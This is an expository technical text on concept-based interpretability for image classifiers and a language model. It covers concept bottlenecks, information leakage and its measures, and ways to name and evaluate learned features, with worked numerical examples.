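After learning a dictionary without labels, researchers have to work out what each entry detects. They can instead choose named concepts first, collect examples of each, and train the network until one feature tracks each concept. But this training only requires a feature to match its concept on the training examples. The feature can still carry other information, which later layers may use.

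### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) gives each concept its own axis in a layer. The method first removes the correlations between the layer's activations, then rotates each axis towards the examples of its concept.

Take a layer with two neurons, and measure their activations h₁ and h₂ from their averages. Suppose each has a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so they tend to rise together. The whitening step computes

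a = 0.75h₁ − 0.25h₂

b = −0.25h₁ + 0.75h₂

Now a and b are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Any rotation preserves both properties, so the method can rotate the axes to fit the concepts. If photos of wheels average (1.3, 1.5) on the original neurons, they average (0.6, 0.8) on a and b. The new axis 0.6a + 0.8b points toward that average, so the photos average 1 on this axis and 0 on the perpendicular axis.

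The second axis may not fit its concept as well. Suppose it should represent "road", and photos of roads average (0, 1) on a and b. The rotation with the highest total then gives each set of photos an average of 0.89 on its own axis and 0.45 on the other. Wheels and roads often appear together, so accurate detectors for them would be correlated, but whitening forces the axes to be uncorrelated.

Chen and colleagues put this step inside the network and alternated between training the network to classify and aligning the axes with the concepts. But the layer has many more axes than there are concepts, and later layers can use all of them, so a correctly named "wheel" axis may contribute little to the classification.

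### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) describes a model without unnamed axes. Its encoder predicts annotated concepts from a photo, and its head predicts the class from those concept scores alone. A user can correct a wrong concept score, and the class prediction changes accordingly.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the annotations, and the head learns to classify from the annotations themselves. In sequential training, the head learns from the finished encoder's scores instead. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

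λ × (concept error) + (class error)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

The concepts also have to contain enough information for the task. When Parisini and colleagues trained a head on the true values of the 112 CUB attributes that bottleneck models usually use, it classified every bird correctly, probably because that version of the dataset gives all photos of a species the same attribute labels. When they removed a large share of the attributes, accuracy fell to 83.6 percent.

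### Concepts from language models

Few datasets have annotations like CUB's, so label-free bottlenecks use other models in place of annotators. In LF-CBM (2023), a language model lists visual features for each class, and the image-text model CLIP rates how well each phrase fits each photo. A layer on top of an existing network learns to reproduce these ratings, and a sparse linear layer uses its outputs to classify the photo. The lists can include things that no photo shows, such as "loud music".

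*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) checks the phrases with an object detector. For each training photo, the detector searches for the phrases listed for that photo's class and draws a box around whatever it finds. The method drops phrases the detector never finds, and trains the concept layer on whole photos and on crops around the boxes.

The detector searches only for phrases from the correct class's list, so the labels depend on the class as well as the picture. If "black beak" is on the list for cormorants but not for crows, a crow with a visible black beak is labeled as not having one. These labels can therefore train the concept layer to detect something closer to "black beak on a cormorant".

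### PS-CBM: choosing which classes share a concept

Separate lists for each class also produce duplicates, such as "a tail" for airplanes, dogs and horses. Putting every phrase in one pool for all classes avoids this, but a class can then draw on unrelated concepts. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) proposed a compromise, PS-CBM, which assigns each concept only to the classes it is relevant to.

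They first give GPT-4o the name of each class and a few varied photos, and ask for visual concepts. They then use CLIP to rate how well every phrase fits every photo, and discard phrases that fit even their best-matching photos poorly. To find duplicates, they list each phrase's ratings across all photos and compute the cosine similarity between every pair of lists. The merging algorithm keeps the phrase with the most neighbours above a similarity threshold, deletes those neighbours, and repeats until every phrase has been kept or deleted. Each kept phrase takes over the classes of the phrases it replaces, so if "four legs" from the dog list replaces "four sturdy legs" from the horse list, it becomes a shared concept of dogs and horses.

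The threshold, between 0.9996 and 0.9999, is less strict than it sounds. CLIP's ratings are usually positive and close together, so even unrelated phrases have similar lists of ratings. For example, ratings of (0.25, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.20, 0.25) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the two phrases fit different photos best. After subtracting each list's average, the similarity is −0.5. The method also merges phrases that get similar ratings on the same photos, whether or not they mean the same thing. "Hooves" and "mane" could merge if they nearly always appear together.

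After merging, each class may keep up to K concepts that belong to it alone. A photo gets the label for a concept if its class is on the concept's list and CLIP's rating is above 0.20. A concept layer then learns these labels, and a sparse linear layer learns the classes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes, deer and horses shared "hooves" and "long neck", cars and trucks shared "headlights", and only birds had "a beak".

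To weigh accuracy against the number of concepts, Zhao and colleagues define concept-efficient accuracy:

CEA = accuracy / (logₖ m)^β

Here m is the number of concepts in the model, and k is the number of yes-or-no concepts needed to give every class a different combination. For 200 classes, k is 8, since seven concepts allow only 128 combinations. The team sets β to 0.25. With 512 concepts, log₈ 512 is 3, so an accuracy of 70 percent gives a CEA of 53.2. Doubling the number of concepts at the same accuracy lowers the CEA to 51.8.

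The averages over 11 datasets were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Concepts | CEA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 72.9 | 718 | 55.2 |
| VLG-CBM | 75.2 | 732 | 57.0 |
| DN-CBM (concepts from a sparse autoencoder) | 77.3 | 8,192 | 53.4 |
| PS-CBM | 78.3 | 545 | 59.0 |

PS-CBM even beat the 76.3 percent average of an ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP features. Two linear layers in a row can represent only what one can, so if PS-CBM's concept layer is linear, as it usually is in these models, the gain must come from the training rather than from a richer description of the photos.

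Accuracy rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues allowed one exclusive concept per class instead of none, and hardly changed beyond two. They attribute this to the benefit of a few specific concepts. However, all the positive labels for an exclusive concept come from one class, so the feature can fit them by detecting the class instead of the concept. CEA can't reveal this, since it would stay the same if every concept had a random name. They also argue that using fewer concepts reduces the risk of leakage, but they did not measure leakage.

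### How a score for "red wing" can encode the species

Leakage means that a concept's score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose four species are equally common and an encoder gives their photos these scores for "red wing":

| Species | Red wing? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 |
| B | Yes | 0.75 |
| C | No | 0.25 |
| D | No | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the encoder is right about the wings on every photo. The true label only narrows the species down to two, so a head that used it alone would be right half the time. But the score distinguishes all four species. A linear head can use it by giving each species the logit 2ts − t², where s is the photo's score and t is the species' typical score from the table. The species whose typical score is closest to s then always has the highest logit.

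The explanation "species B, because of the red wing" would be misleading, since species A has red wings too. Correcting the score can also make the prediction wrong. If a user raises the score from 0.75 to 1 on a photo of species B because the wing is plainly red, the head switches to species A.

Two papers from 2021 drew attention to the problem: *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues. According to Srivastava and colleagues' summary of the two papers' experiments, concept scores carried information about the class even when the concepts were irrelevant to it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that sequential training leaked about as much information as joint training. Margeloiu and colleagues traced the scores back to the pixels and found that the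 scores did not depend on the parts of the image the concepts describe.

### Random concepts as a control

If irrelevant concepts can predict the class, high accuracy is poor evidence that a model's concepts mean anything. Yan and colleagues showed in 2023 that randomly chosen phrases came close to carefully chosen ones once there were enough of them. Srivastava and colleagues explain why. Suppose a network's activation vector has two entries, z₁ and z₂, and two meaningless "concepts" have the scores c₁ = z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − 2z₂. A class with the logit 3z₁ can be rebuilt exactly as 2c₁ + c₂. In general, they prove that if d is the length of the activation vector, k random linear concepts reproduce any linear classifier with an expected squared error of at most

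λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where w contains the classifier's weights and λ_max is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. With d or more random concepts, the error is zero.

The result assumes that the head can use all the concepts. The team therefore proposed comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts, the average number with a non-zero weight per class. With five per class, the models classified this percentage of test photos correctly:

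| Concept layer | CUB, CLIP features | CUB, ResNet-18 features | ImageNet, CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4 | 68.9 | 18.0 |
| LF-CBM | 31.4 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4 | 75.8 | 59.7 |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the limit controls leakage, because random concepts do much worse under it. That holds for the CLIP features, but with ResNet-18, random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 points and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM, probably because the network's features already separated the bird species well. So a short list of concepts isn't enough to show that their names matter, and each new network needs its own random control. The same kind of control also works for concepts extracted from an existing network.

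### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a concept's score with its true label. Their concepts-task leakage is

CTL = [ I(score; class) − I(label; class) ] / H(class)

with negative values set to zero. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and H is the number of bits needed to identify the class. In the example with four species, identifying the species takes 2 bits. The score reveals both and the label reveals one, so CTL is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5.

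Their second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), is how much more information two scores share than the corresponding true labels do. Suppose species A and C have long tails. Then knowing whether a bird has red wings doesn't help predict whether its tail is long. But if both scores encode the species, each score determines the other, and ICL reaches its maximum of 1.

Concept accuracy can miss the extra information that concept scores carry. In one comparison on images of simple 3D shapes, two models both predicted every concept and every class correctly. Replacing their concept scores with the true concept values left one model at its best possible accuracy and the other 67 points below it. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) and interconcept leakage (ICL) were clearly higher for the model that lost accuracy.

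Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 on CUB and lowest on photos of skin lesions, where CTL accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the loss. An older measure, computed by training small networks to predict one concept from another concept's score, had a correlation with the loss of 0.44 on CUB and about zero on the skin lesions.

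Other measures use classification directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one classifier on predicted concepts and another on true ones, and counts any advantage of the predicted concepts as leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also use classifiers to estimate the extra information. In their mostly synthetic tests, the choice of classifier affected how stable the estimate was. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training photos and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the photo or its class, so accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The paper's own model passed this test, while LF-CBM leaked strongly.

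A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage (CTL) scores of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for ECBM, another design. ECBM scores so low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Remedies and what they cost

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would make species A and B indistinguishable in the example, as they should be if "red wing" is the only concept. Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage in models that combined such hard scores with independent training. Independent training is also needed because a head that learns from predicted scores could still use patterns in the encoder's mistakes. However, a model built this way cannot compensate for missing concepts. With the reduced attribute list for CUB, it could not be expected to exceed 83.6 percent accuracy even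 if it predicted every remaining attribute correctly.

With soft scores, a larger λ reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and when λ was above about 10, the models began to learn the task poorly. Missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and a linear head increased it in 7 of 9 when the class depended non-linearly on the concepts. Researchers choose a simple last layer because people can read it, but it can therefore make the concepts feeding it less trustworthy.

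Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. This raises accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that it tends to amplify leakage. Parisini and colleagues report that one such model classified CUB photos about equally well with up to 90 percent of the concepts removed. The vectors of the remaining concepts must have carried the missing information.

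A side channel carries that information in unnamed features alongside the named ones. This can help keep it out of the named scores, but the model may come to rely mainly on the side channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a direct route for leakage. They also violate the condition in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) that an interpretable model's concepts should determine its output.

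Limiting the number of concepts per class also lowers accuracy. On CUB with CLIP features, VLG-CBM's accuracy averaged 66.0 percent over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, but was 60.4 percent with five. LF-CBM's accuracy averaged 52.7 percent and was 31.4 percent with five.

### A language model with a fixed concept library

The company Guide Labs applied these ideas to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) fixed a library of 33,732 concepts before training the model. To build the library, they had another language model tag 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped these into 80,000 clusters, removed the incoherent ones, had the tagging model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. An annotation model then labelled about 11 billion passages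 with the resulting concepts.

People rated how well different names fitted the words most typical of a concept. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This check covered only 34 concepts. The labels on the passages are less reliable. A language model rated the relevance of the annotation model's labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average, on passages the annotation model had not seen.

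Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words. Just before its output layer, a concept module splits the activation vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum of learned vectors, one per named concept, each multiplied by how active its concept is. The second, u, is a similar sum over about 100,000 concepts without names. The residual, ε, is what remains. Because the output layer is linear, each word's logit is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

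That exactness is weaker evidence than it seems, because ε is defined as the remainder. The equation would hold even if the concept vectors were random, and the output layer receives the same h as it would without the module. Training therefore has to make the output depend on the concepts. The team randomly drops ε during training, penalises correlation between k and u, and often replaces the predicted concepts with the annotated ones to limit leakage, as in independent training. They tried removing ε altogether, but kept it because the model became noticeably less capable without it.

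The team trained the final model on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Its average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller models, the concept module had what the team considers a small, fixed effect on how quickly performance improved with compute. The module makes up about 4 percent of the final model's parameters and would make up a smaller share of a larger model's.

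Madsen and colleagues test whether outputs depend on the concepts by adding up the absolute contributions of the three parts to a logit and computing the share that comes from k and u. This share was 87.6 percent, but it includes the unnamed concepts, u. If k contributed 1 point, u 6 and ε 1, the share would be 87.5 percent, but the named concepts, k, would supply only an eighth of the total. By the standard of Barbiero and colleagues, the named concepts do not determine the output, because u and ε can change the output while k stays the same.

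Another test examines the words that each named concept's vector promotes most. A language model rated how well these words fit the concept's name at 3.77 out of 5. Neither this test nor the team's other scaling metrics measures whether a concept's activation carries information beyond its label. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, giving the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Such a concept's contribution to the output would be correct, but its name would be incomplete.

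The team also tested whether adding a concept's vector to the activations, a technique called steering, makes the model write about that concept. They tried this with 72 random concepts on a late checkpoint from the main training run, and a language model scored the texts from 0 to 2:

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
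| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering brought out the concept slightly more than prompting did, but the text was much worse. This shows that the vectors can influence what the model writes, but not that the model relied on them for its ordinary outputs, since adding any vector that promotes words about volcanoes would produce more text about volcanoes. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the team steered. The team attributes this to the model not having seen such interventions in training, and added a steering phase to the last 150 billion tokens.

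## Naming features after training and testing the names

Sparse autoencoders and classifiers like QPM produce features that have numbers instead of names. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the few images on which it is strongest and writing down what they have in common. Some do this by eye and others use a program, but either way the name is a guess about every image the feature responds to. It can fit the few images used to choose it and still be wrong about the rest.

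### Why the strongest images mislead

Precision and recall measure how well a name fits a feature. Of the images on which the feature is active, precision is the share that show the named concept. Of the images that show the concept, recall is the share on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 images out of 10,000, and 80 of the 100 show a wheel. The name "wheel" then has a precision of 80/100, or 0.8. But if 800 images in the set show wheels, the feature is inactive on 720 of them, and the name's recall is only 80/800, or 0.1.

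This feature might detect spokes, or wheels seen exactly from the side. Anyone who relied on the name would expect it to respond to a photo with a wheel, and would be wrong nine times out of ten. You can't discover this from the top images, because the feature is active on all of them.

A name can also be too narrow. O'Mahony and colleagues split one feature into apples and sports scenes. If a feature like that were active on every apple photo, an equal number of sports photos, and nothing else, the name "apple" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. This would also not show in a gallery if the images that activated the feature most strongly were all of apples.

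### Overlap with labelled regions

David Bau and colleagues automated naming in 2017 with Network Dissection. They compiled Broden, a dataset in which people had labelled regions of images with about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, summarise the procedure. It enlarges a neuron's map to the size of the image and marks the positions where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5 percent for the whole dataset. It then compares the marked area with the labelled area of each concept, over all images:

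IoU = (area in both) / (area in at least one)

IoU stands for intersection over union. If it is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector of that concept.

Low precision and low recall both reduce this score. If we count images instead of areas, "wheel" in the example above scores 80/(100 + 800 − 80), or about 0.10. The cut-off is easier to pass for small concepts than for large ones. If a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 10,000, and they overlap in 500, the IoU is 0.048, so the neuron gets the name even though half of its marks lie outside the concept and 95 percent of the concept is unmarked. But a neuron marks only about 0.5 percent of all positions, so for a concept that covers more than 12.5 percent of them, such as perhaps "sky", even perfectly placed marks would score below the 0.04 cut-off.

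### Directions fitted to examples: TCAV

Network Dissection starts from a neuron and looks for a concept. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which starts from a concept and looks for a direction. The user collects images of, say, stripes, along with some random images. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart by their activation vectors, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector v. For an image x and a class with the logit y, the sensitivity is

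S(x) = ∇y(x) · v

∇y is the logit's gradient with respect to the activations, so S estimates how much the logit would rise if the activations moved slightly towards "stripes". The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photos, the score is 0.9.

A linear classifier returns some direction for any two sets of images, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the vector many times with different random images and compare the scores with those of vectors fitted to random images in place of the stripes. They accept the concept only if the difference is statistically significant.

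This comparison detects meaningless directions but not ones that mix concepts. If most of the striped examples also show grass, v may point partly towards grass, and its scores could still differ clearly from the random ones. The score also doesn't depend on the size of S, so an effect of 0.001 counts as much as an effect of 5. If the layer feeds directly into a linear output, the gradient is the class's list of weights, so S is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1.

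### Matching activations to words: CLIP-Dissect

Both methods need images that someone has labelled or collected for each concept. Oikarinen and Weng avoided this with CLIP. Their method takes any set of images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common English ones. CLIP rates every word on every image, and the method records the feature's average activation on the same images. It then picks the word whose ratings best match the activations. The basic form of the matching score is

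score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

B is the set of images that activate the feature most. The first term is high if the word t fits all of them, and the second lowers the score of words that fit almost any image. The version that worked best gives each image a degree of membership in B between 0 and 1. The score still depends mainly on the strongest images, so it has much the same weakness as a gallery.

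Oikarinen and Weng checked the names using output neurons, whose correct names are their classes. For a network trained to recognise types of scene, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58 percent of the 267 neurons whose names were on Broden's list, compared with 44 percent for Network Dissection. But output neurons are designed to detect classes, so these results are little evidence about shared features. Oikarinen and Weng also judged the names of 500 randomly chosen neurons and rated 65.5 percent a good match.

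How accurate the names are depends heavily on the word list. For a network trained on ImageNet, the average similarity between the chosen and correct names, measured with a language model, was 0.97 when the list contained only ImageNet's class names, 0.53 with the 20,000 common words, and 0.42 with Broden's concepts.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect to six of the concepts behind FaCT's mistake of classifying a basketball photo as volleyball. They picked the best of the top three words for each concept, which gave "balls", "jerseys", "rugby", "flexible", "volleyball" and "basketball". They describe the "rugby" concept as a person with a shirt and the "flexible" concept as limbs. The words are related to the pictures, but a reader who saw only "flexible" probably wouldn't think of limbs. The names "volleyball" and "basketball" went to the two concepts that each contributed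 to only one of the logits. These names may be accurate, but explaining the output "volleyball" by a concept called "volleyball" is as circular as explaining it by a class detector.

### Q-SENN's names and the 312 bird attributes

Norrenbrock and colleagues developed a similar method for Q-SENN and checked it against human annotations. They turned each of CUB's 312 attributes into a prompt, such as "This is a photo of a red wing of a bird", and had CLIP compute the similarity sᵢₜ between every training photo i and every prompt t. They then standardised each feature j by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and used the results vᵢⱼ as weights:

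aⱼₜ = Σ (over photos) vᵢⱼ sᵢₜ

These numbers form the alignment matrix. A feature's name is the attribute with the highest value in its row.

For example, suppose a feature has the values 2, 2, 0 and 0 on four photos, which become 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the photos' similarities to "red wing" are 0.28, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.20, the alignment is 0.54 − 0.42 = 0.12. If their similarities to "white belly" are 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.28, the alignment is 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02. "White belly" fits every photo better, but "red wing" has the higher alignment because its similarities follow the feature more closely. However, the formula doesn't standardise the similarities, so if two prompts correlate equally well with a feature, the one whose similarities vary more across photos gets the higher value.

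To check the names, the team used the annotations to rank all the attributes for each feature by the difference in means used in the attribute alignment score. They then looked up where the name chosen with CLIP ranked. They repeated this within the name's own type, so that "red wing" was ranked only against other wing colours.

| How the name was chosen | Average rank among 312 attributes | Average rank within the type |
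|---|---|---|
| At random | 156.5 | 7.3 |
| Best single ordering for all features | 122.9 | 8.0 |
| Alignment with CLIP | 43.1 | 2.7 |

The second row uses the annotations to find the best single ordering when every feature gets the same list. The CLIP names do much better, so they reflect differences between the features.

Such a name is a weak caption for a single feature, though, because an average rank of 43 means that about 42 other attributes fit the feature better. It is more useful when someone already knows the type of attribute. If they know that a feature concerns wing colour, for example, CLIP will usually suggest the right colour or one close to it. The alignment value also indicates how far to trust a name. When the team divided the features into four equal groups by alignment, the median name in the top three groups ranked first within its type. They suspect that many features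 in the lowest group respond to things that CUB's annotators didn't label. A cautious user could leave those features unnamed.

Even a name that ranks first could be wrong because the feature could be detecting a single species that has the attribute, as with attribute alignment. Many attributes also occur together. If most birds with red wings also have red backs, it is hard to tell from the annotations which of the two the feature responds to.

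### Names as the starting point: language-anchored decomposition

The naming methods above describe features that already exist, apart from TCAV, which fits a direction to a concept the user has chosen. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, July 2026) proposed language-anchored decomposition (LAD), in which names help determine the directions. ICE and CRAFT approximate the table of activations A by UWᵀ and learn both the amounts U and the feature vectors W. LAD replaces U with ratings from CLIP and at first learns only W.

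For each class, GPT-4o-mini proposes visual concepts of two or three words, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. Filters remove near-duplicates and phrases containing the class name, until 25 remain. To find out where in a photo each phrase applies, LAD draws a small red circle at every point of a grid in turn, and CLIP rates how well the marked photo fits the phrase. The ratings form a table S with one row per grid position and one column per phrase. LAD then looks for the non-negative W that minimises

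½ ‖A − SWᵀ‖²

To explain a new photo, the method keeps W but replaces CLIP's ratings with new scores Ŝ. It computes these from the network's activations on that photo, by minimising the same error over all non-negative Ŝ. The final scores therefore come from a different source than the names.

Two neurons and two grid positions are enough to show what this means. The first neuron has the value 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, and the other neuron does the opposite. CLIP's ratings hardly differ:

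| | "Pointy ears" | "Green eyes" |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Position 2 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The best non-negative feature vectors are (2.08, 0) for "pointy ears" and (0, 2.08) for "green eyes". With these fixed, the new scores at position 1 are 0.48 for "pointy ears" and 0 for "green eyes", and the reverse at position 2. CLIP's ratings differed by only 0.02, but each position now has a non-zero score for only one phrase. If the ratings had been reversed, the two phrases would have swapped vectors and scores, while the reconstruction and every score calculated from it would have stayed the same. CLIP therefore determines which name goes with which score, although the final scores follow the classifier.

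Akash and colleagues argue that the classifier, not CLIP, determines which named concepts remain, and give two pieces of evidence. The first is that concept scores on 50 images were fairly uniform before the optimisation and much more spread out afterwards, with low scores for some phrases. This confirms that the activations change the scores, but not that the high-scoring phrases are the right ones, since the scores in the small example also spread out however the names are assigned.

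They also replaced CLIP's ratings with learned amounts, which is ordinary NMF on the same activations. On 500 ImageNet classes, the reconstruction still preserved 100 percent of predictions, but the score on a deletion test, which removes the most important concepts and measures how far the prediction degrades, fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The team concludes that language steers the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. The ratings clearly affect which directions it finds, but language isn't necessary for a good result, because FACE scored 0.939 and CRAFT 0.808 in the same comparison without it. Shuffling the 25 names also wouldn't change the deletion score. A better control would be to run LAD on electric guitars with the phrases for cats. If deletion worked equally well, the meaning of the phrases could not be the reason.

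The percentages that LAD displays beside its concepts are shares of the reconstruction, not of the logit, and their formula doesn't include the class weights. A concept could therefore have a high percentage and contribute nothing to the class's logit.

In the team's examples, the phrase "maple neck" consistently highlighted the guitar's neck across photos, whereas FACE's leading concept moved between different parts. The method did less well on photos of skin lesions. Phrases such as "irregular shape" mostly highlighted the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin instead of the interior, which dermatologists consider more important, and the deletion score was only 0.418. The score with a vision transformer was 0.02, which isn't comparable because the transformer classifies from a separate summary that LAD leaves unchanged, but the maps were also poor. "Large ears" covered an elephant's whole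 head, and "cold blooded", a phrase for crocodiles that describes something a photo can't show, highlighted rocks and water. The team inspected such maps by eye and did not use Network Dissection's approach of measuring their overlap with labelled parts.

### Concepts defined in the input

In October 2026, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, proposed to avoid the naming problem by defining concepts outside the network. Their method, DictXAI, starts with a dictionary of input patterns d₁, …, d_K. For images, these could be short strokes, each with a fixed position, angle and width. DictXAI writes an image as a sum of a few patterns plus a remainder d₀:

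x = α₁d₁ + … + α_K d_K + d₀

The sum is exactly the original image, so the network's output doesn't change. One way to measure the importance of pattern j is to subtract it from the image:

Rⱼ = f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ)

A feature defined as a stroke at 45 degrees can't be misnamed in the way that a feature called "wheel" can. The same dictionary also works for any network that takes the same kind of input, which makes networks easier to compare.

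In one experiment, the team added a watermark to every training image of a handwritten 6, so that a network could recognise the digit by the watermark alone. They supplied the watermark's location, removed the patterns that overlapped most with it, and trained a new network on the cleaned images. On test images where the watermark appeared equally often with every digit, the new network's accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained without watermarks, for all three kinds of watermark. In another experiment, the dictionary contained 300,000 wave shapes, and the network classified heart recordings by how long one part of each heartbeat lasted. According to the explanation, the network mainly detected the wide waves.

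DictXAI explains how the output depends on patterns in the input, but it doesn't identify the features the network computes along the way. Its concepts are also more basic than "wheel", which would need a separate pattern for every size, position and viewing angle. Because the dictionary can contain more patterns than the image has pixels, different sums of patterns can produce the same image. DictXAI selects one using a rule that favors small coefficients and doesn't involve the network.

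### Testing the scores that judge names

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) scores how well a name fits a feature by comparing the feature's activations on generated pictures of the named concept with its activations on ordinary photos, which serve as controls. One score, the AUC, is the share of all pairs of a generated picture and a control photo in which the generated picture activates the feature more. The other is the difference between the two mean activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the control photos.

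A check on the output neurons of a ResNet-18 compared true names with random ones. True names had an average AUC of 0.98, and random names had 0.47, which is close to chance. The differences in means were 6.46 and −0.11, respectively. This shows that the scores can detect a completely wrong name, but the names that cause trouble in practice tend to be nearly right.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for judging such names. They started with the correct concept for a neuron and a list of the images that show it. In one test, they deleted a random half of the labels, which imitates a name that is too narrow, like "dog" for a detector of pets. In the other, they added as many wrong labels as correct ones, which imitates a name that is too broad, like "animal". A good score should fall in both tests. The table shows how often some of the scores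 fell, averaged over several vision and language models.

| Score | Fell with labels missing (% of neurons) | Fell with extra labels (% of neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top images that show the concept | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Difference in means, as in CoSy | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Correlation over all images | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Correlation over top and random images | 87.8 | 60.3 |

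The first row is precision as defined above. It never fell when a name became too broad, which is the problem with the "wheel" feature. (The team treats the name as predicting the neuron instead of the reverse, so "precision" and "recall" are swapped in their paper.) The last row matters for language models, where researchers often save effort by computing the correlation on a mixture of top and random examples. In trials with real and idealised neurons, only five scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall into one number) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

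Most of the others failed because real features are rarely active. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on exactly the 1 percent of images that show its concept, and 0 elsewhere. The difference in means between labelled and unlabelled images is 1. If half the labels are removed, the mean on labelled images stays at 1 and the mean on the rest rises to only 0.5/99.5, or about 0.005. The difference falls only to 0.995, while the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Q-SENN's check used a difference in means as its ground truth, so the ranking behind the 43.1 can also favour attributes that are too narrow.

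CoSy can overrate a name that is too narrow, whichever formula it uses. If a feature detects pets but is named "dog", every generated dog image activates it and most control photos don't. The name gets a nearly perfect score because nobody examines the control photos of cats that also activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on generated images alone. *LINE* (2026), a newer naming method, also generates images of candidate concepts, so CoSy would partly be testing its names on the same kind of image used to produce them.

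The team also tested the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as output neurons. They measured how reliably each score was higher for correct names than for wrong ones, with 1 being perfect. The results were 0.88 for correlation over all images, 0.81 for IoU, and 0.67 for the share of top images that show the concept. Correlation is therefore a sensible default if the labels are good and the images are suitable.

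### How the choice of images changes the names

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) changed only the images, explaining one scene classifier with two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, both part of Broden. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the dataset. Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron could respond to both concepts, but the name from one dataset usually scored below the cut-off of 0.04 in the other.

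The concept activation vectors used in TCAV were no more stable. For 32 concepts, the vectors from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (0 means perpendicular), yet each vector detected its concept well in its own dataset. This is possibly because a concept appears alongside different things in each dataset, so its vector can partly represent grass in one and furniture in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the network's training data, though few such datasets have concept labels.

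They also question whether networks use the named concepts at all. They trained linear detectors for Broden's concepts on the features of a standard network and measured how well these ranked images with the concept above the others. The median score was 7.6 percent for concepts and 37.5 percent for scene classes. "Bathroom" was easier to recognise than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub", the concepts that supposedly explained it. They argue that a network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising something harder, and that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

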